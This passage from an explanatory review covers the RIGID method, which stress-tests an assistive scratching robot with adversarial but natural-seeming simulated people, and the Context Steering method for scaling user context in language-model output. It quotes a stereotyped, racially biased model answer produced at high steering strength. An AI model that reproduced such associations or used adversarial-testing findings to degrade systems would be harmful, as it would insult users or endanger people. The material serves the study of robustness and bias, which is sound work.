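The winning method continued training an ordinarily trained robot with some of the adversarial people mixed in, at a rate of 15%. Its area is low partly because the same kind of search produced both the training cases and the test cases. Still, the extra training did not reduce the robot's success with natural people, whereas the robot that trained with several people at once became more robust but less helpful.

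The paper's text describes the existing robust methods as an improvement on ordinary reinforcement learning, but PALM did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning by this measure. The gap is small and may be noise, since the area varies between training runs of the same method. PALM also trained with itches anywhere on the arms, while the basic task had two fixed spots. The result does not support the idea that a robot that generalises to new people will also withstand adversarial ones, though the 2022 paper did not claim that it would.

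### The expert and the ordinary users

The researchers recruited eight novices for a virtual reality test like the one from 2020, to find out whether live people could produce failures that RIGID had missed. The novices learned about the task, watched three successful episodes and then received the robot's help. One of the paper's authors also took part as an expert, but tried to make the robot collide with the person. The test covered two robots, both trained in the ordinary way but from different random starting points.

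All the behaviour of the novices and the expert fell below the frontier, meaning that for anything a live person did, RIGID had found behaviour that was at least as natural and made the robots perform worse. The expert made the robots fail, but the project page describes these failures as exaggerated and unnatural.

The live and simulated results also matched on which robot was more fragile. That robot had the larger area under its frontier, and the expert found it easier to break because extending an arm was enough to set it rotating out of control. Jerry He and colleagues present this as evidence that RIGID can predict how a robot will perform in deployment, but two robots and one expert's impression are limited evidence for that claim. In the 2020 experiment, which measured success rates with live people, the simulation was badly wrong about one of the two robots tested.

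The novices' results also depend on the simulation more than they appear to. They were told to perform movements similar to those they had just watched, in their own way, which steered them towards what the discriminator already counted as natural. A live person could have disproved the frontier by landing above it, but nine people landing below it cannot show that it is complete. It was in fact incomplete, because when the researchers replaced the discriminator with a statistic that compares two sets of movements directly, the search found some failures that the original had missed.

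A study with fifteen other novices tested whether RIGID's naturalness scores matched human judgment. Participants saw a reference movement from the simulation, then two moments with similar naturalness scores, one from RIGID's adversarial people and one from a live user, and chose the one closer to the reference. They had no strong preference, as one would expect if the scores were right. In two further studies with five novices each, participants rated the more adversarial behaviour as more dangerous and the more natural behaviour as closer to the reference.

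However, the fifteen judges compared still images, and the discriminator also scores each moment separately, with no memory of the one before. A series of ordinary poses could therefore count as natural even if nobody would move through them in that order. Jerry He and colleagues acknowledge that a measure with memory might reveal subtler failures, but say it would be harder to train.

What counts as natural also depends on whose movements the discriminator learned from. It learned from 40 recordings of a simulated person with a robot trained to help that person. If none of them includes a tremor, a user with a tremor will look unnatural, and a failure that injures such a user will appear at the unnatural end of the frontier, which designers have the most reason to ignore. Jerry He and colleagues recommend using data from real people instead. The 40 recordings total about ten minutes, so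 a first attempt would not need many volunteers.

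## Experiments on personalised language model output

Users of a language model can type in who they are, whereas the scratching robot had to infer what its user needed from how they moved. The difficulty is deciding how much this information should change the model's answer. A toddler and a physics professor need different explanations of Newton's second law, but a user who mentions their race probably wants the same explanation they would have received otherwise. In *Context Steering* (2025), Jerry He, Pandey, Schrum and Dragan proposed a method, Context Steering (CoS), that turns the effect of user information up or down while the model writes, without retraining it.

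### Contextual influence and λ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

CoS runs the model twice at each step, once with the user's context and once without. Write $c$ for the context ("I am a toddler"), $q$ for the request ("Explain Newton's second law to me") and $x$ for a possible next token. Both runs also see the answer so far, which the formulas here leave out. The contextual influence on a token is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

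$$F(x) = \log P(x \mid c, q) - \log P(x \mid q)$$

It is positive if the context makes the token more likely and negative if the context makes it less likely. CoS multiplies the influence by a number, λ, and adds the result to the with-context score:

$$\log P_\lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid c, q) + \lambda F(x) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This λ is unrelated to the one in RIGID, which weighted naturalness.)

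Because the formula starts from the with-context score, λ = 0 gives the answer the model would write if the user typed the context in front of the request. At λ = −1, the model answers as if the user had left the context out. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the context's influence, and positive values exaggerate it. Below −1, the answer moves away from what the context suggests.

In an invented example with only three possible tokens, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 with the context and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 without it. For each token, CoS divides the with-context probability by the without-context one, raises the result to the power λ, and multiplies it by the with-context probability. At λ = 1 this gives 0.90, 0.033 and 0.60. Dividing these by their total, 1.533, gives the third row of the table.

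| λ | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Token C becomes less likely as λ rises, although the context has no effect on it. A high λ therefore also lowers the probability of neutral words that the answer may need.

The toddler example shows the same effect in actual output. At λ = −1 the model gives a textbook definition, and at 0 it calls the law a "super cool secret code". At 3 it describes itself giggling and bouncing the reader on its knee, and writes "TODDLER" in capitals. At −3 the definition is slightly more formal than with no context.

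### Film descriptions

The main test of personalisation used requests of the form "I like comedy movies, tell me about *Blade Runner 2049*". Jerry He and colleagues used ten films and seven genres (ten according to the appendix), and deliberately paired films with genres that did not fit them. The model was Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from 2023. With a high λ, it described the film as science fiction and then looked for moments of humour in it.

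Eight participants each rated 70 responses, one for each of 14 film and genre pairs at five settings of λ (−1, 0, 1, 2 and 3). Without knowing the settings, they scored each response from 1 (not personalised) to 5 (personalised). Scores rose with λ, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (p < 0.001), where 1 would mean that a higher λ always went with a higher score. The trend held for most individual films.

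The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, score each response five times with nearly the same instructions. Its scores did not reliably rise with λ. About 79% of them were a 3 or a 4, and Jerry He and colleagues suspected that the model gave middling scores regardless of how personalised the response was. The human ratings are better evidence because the question was whether people notice the difference, but they come from only eight people.

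The study also measured only personalisation. The researchers told participants to ignore factual accuracy, so the ratings cannot show whether a higher λ makes answers less accurate. The toddler example gives some reason to worry that it does, because at λ = 1, well within the range the researchers consider stable, the model explained Newton's second law as "when you run really fast and you get bigger and bigger".

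The study used two settings for comparison, a request without the genre (λ = −1) and an ordinary request with it (λ = 0). Participants did not see responses to a more emphatic prompt, such as a request to relate everything in the film to comedy. The study therefore shows that λ controls how personalised an answer seems, but not whether a user could get the same effect with a more emphatic prompt.

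### Tests of bias

In the bias experiments in the 2024 preprint, the researchers used a sentence about equal treatment as the context instead of a fact about the user. They added a line such as "All people should be treated equally regardless of age" and increased its influence.

The first test used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about age, gender, religion and other characteristics. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text does not reveal this, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Jerry He and colleagues used a random 75% of the questions on each subject and took the answer with the highest probability under CoS. They focused on T0pp and Mistral-7b-instruct because the small models Llama2-7b and GPT-J did no better than guessing.

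On these ambiguous questions, accuracy rose with λ for both models. The researchers wrote in the main text that bias fell across all topics, but in the results caption they wrote that it fell for "most subjects".

BBQ also has a version of each question that supplies the missing fact, for example that the grandson was struggling with the app. On these versions, the equal-treatment sentence lowered accuracy across subjects, and its effect on bias varied. Jerry He and colleagues suggested that the sentence may have obscured the extra information and left the matter to future work. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the sentence just made the model more likely to answer "unknown". That answer is always right for the ambiguous questions and always wrong for the others, so the model would improve on one set and get worse on the other without becoming better at telling when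 a stereotype is influencing its answer.

The second test adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations that people may not admit to. In one task, the model had to link names such as Ben and Julia with topics such as management and home. Llama2-7b-Chat responded to each prompt 40 times. As λ rose, it refused more often on every subject, including race, gender, religion and health, typically explaining that such associations are harmful. The researchers counted these refusals as fewer stereotypical judgements. That is reasonable for a task with no good answer, but the results do not show how the model would respond to a legitimate request.

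In another task, the model described two people and then assigned them different duties. Bias decreased on the topics where it had initially been high. This is better evidence of mitigation than the refusals, because the model still had to assign the duties.

### Inferring the context from a text

CoS can also work in reverse, estimating how strongly a particular context influenced a finished text, or which of several contexts best explains it. This uses Bayes' rule in much the same way as inverse reward design.

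The probability of the whole text at a given λ, written $P_\lambda(X \mid c, q)$, is the product of the probabilities CoS gives its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a particular λ is then

$$P(\lambda \mid X, c, q) = \frac{P_\lambda(X \mid c, q)\,P(\lambda)}{\sum_{\lambda'} P_{\lambda'}(X \mid c, q)\,P(\lambda')}$$

where $P(\lambda)$ is how likely that λ seemed before anyone read the text. To infer the context instead, the method keeps λ fixed and compares the candidate contexts:

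$$P(c \mid X, \lambda, q) = \frac{P_\lambda(X \mid c, q)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P_\lambda(X \mid c', q)\,P(c')}$$

In the three-token illustration, suppose the text is just token A and λ is initially equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Token A has a probability of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.59 at those values, so given this text, their probabilities are about 10%, 30% and 60%. The best single estimate is λ = 1.

Jerry He and colleagues applied this method to tweets from the Implicit Hate Dataset, which contains tweets that express hate indirectly. Human annotators had labelled each tweet with its target and the statement it implies, for example that immigrants are invaders. The researchers used the candidate statements as contexts, set λ to −0.5, and chose the statement that made the tweet most probable. For comparison, they asked a language model to classify the tweets directly and had people label them too,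 with 50 to 70 tweets for each target group.

| Target of the tweets | Candidate statements | Guessing | CoS | Language model asked directly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 50% | 82% | 50% | 88% |
| Immigrants | 3 | 33% | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 2 | 50% | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

CoS did far better than the direct question on the first group, somewhat better on the second and slightly worse on the third. People scored only 63% on the third group, so its labels may be hard for anyone to infer.

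The researchers then used the most probable λ to measure how strongly each tweet promoted its implied statement, and compared it with ratings from three people they describe as expert users. They concluded that CoS matched those ratings better than GPT-3.5's scores did, and reported a p-value of 0.0295 for CoS. The p-value indicates that the match is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure how close it is. Jerry He and colleagues suggest that online moderators could use the method because a list of hateful statements is easy to collect, but three raters are too few to show that it would be reliable enough.

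The inferred λ also depends on which context the researcher tests. In another experiment, the team generated science explanations for different kinds of user and measured them against the contexts "I am a beginner at STEM" and "I am familiar with STEM". The explanations for toddlers scored as less suited to beginners than the others, probably because they were full of giggling and play and resembled neither kind of explanation, which made the comparison meaningless. The researchers advise reading the texts first to check that they resemble what the tested context would produce. This is practical for a few explanations but would be difficult for a moderator with millions of posts.

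### From the preprint to the published paper

The May 2024 preprint, *CoS: Enhancing Personalization and Mitigating Bias with Context Steering*, presented personalisation, bias mitigation and the rating of hate speech as three applications of one method. The published version, *Context Steering: Controllable Personalization at Inference Time*, has a new abstract that emphasises personalised recommendations and does not mention bias or hate speech. It describes the Bayesian part more generally, as a way to "infer and quantify correlations between open-ended texts".

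The published version keeps most of the underlying experiments. Its appendix contains the film study, the GPT-3.5 scores, the BBQ test and the details of the tweet experiments. The main BBQ results appear to have moved there from the body of the paper. The appendix of both versions includes the drop in accuracy on questions that supply the missing fact.

The team had already varied the emphasis in three workshop versions for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in late 2024. *CoS* (Pandey, Jerry He and colleagues, 2024), written for a workshop on safe generative AI, kept the preprint's full title and proposed the method for "mitigating unwanted influence for reducing model bias". A second version has the same full title, but its abstract covers only personalisation and hate speech. For a workshop on compositional learning, the team shortened the title to *CoS: Enhancing Personalization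 with Context Steering* and limited the abstract to personalisation.

The researchers gave no reason for these changes and did not withdraw the claim about bias. In their *CoS* slide for the 2025 conference, they kept the preprint's title and repeated that bias fell "across all topics" on ambiguous BBQ questions.

### Costs, breakdowns and stereotypes

Fine-tuning a model to personalise its answers requires examples of good responses for each kind of user. CoS needs none, but it has to run the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which many commercial services do not provide.

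Jerry He and colleagues found that the text was generally stable for λ values between −3 and 3 but became incoherent at extreme values. At 7, the toddler's explanation turned into invented words and strings of digits, and at −7 the textbook definition lost its spaces and much of its sense. One possible cause is that the formula can strongly favour a rare token if the context makes it much more likely. If the earlier illustration included a nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 with the context and 0.0001 without it, that token would almost never appear in an ordinary answer. But its ratio of 10 is larger than token A's ratio of 3, so it would have about a 10% chance of coming next at λ = 3 and about a 94% chance at λ = 7.

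Answers can still contain stereotypes within the stable range. The researchers asked Llama2-7b-Chat to explain Newton's second law to "a white person interested in science" and to "a black person interested in science". At low values of λ the answers were similar and mostly factual. At λ = 3 the answer for the white person used an example about pushing a toy car, while the answer for the black person used one about a police officer trying to stop them in the street and advised them to behave respectfully towards law enforcement.

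Jerry He and colleagues called this output potentially harmful and presented it as evidence that CoS can reveal a model's underlying bias. Amplification could help developers notice associations that are too weak to see in ordinary answers. But a developer who raised λ to make a product more personal would amplify the same associations for its users. CoS applies one λ to the whole answer and cannot distinguish differences that help the user from those that insult them. A later method, Cautious Context Steering, learns when context should matter.

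The bias experiments suggest another remedy, adding a sentence about equal treatment and amplifying it. A product that personalises its answers would then have two contexts, the user's information and the sentence about equality, and would probably need a different strength for each. Jerry He and colleagues say the main limitation of CoS is that it is unclear how to control several contexts at once or have them guide different parts of an answer. They also expect the context to lose influence over long inputs because it comes at the beginning. Someone still has to separate the context from the request by hand.
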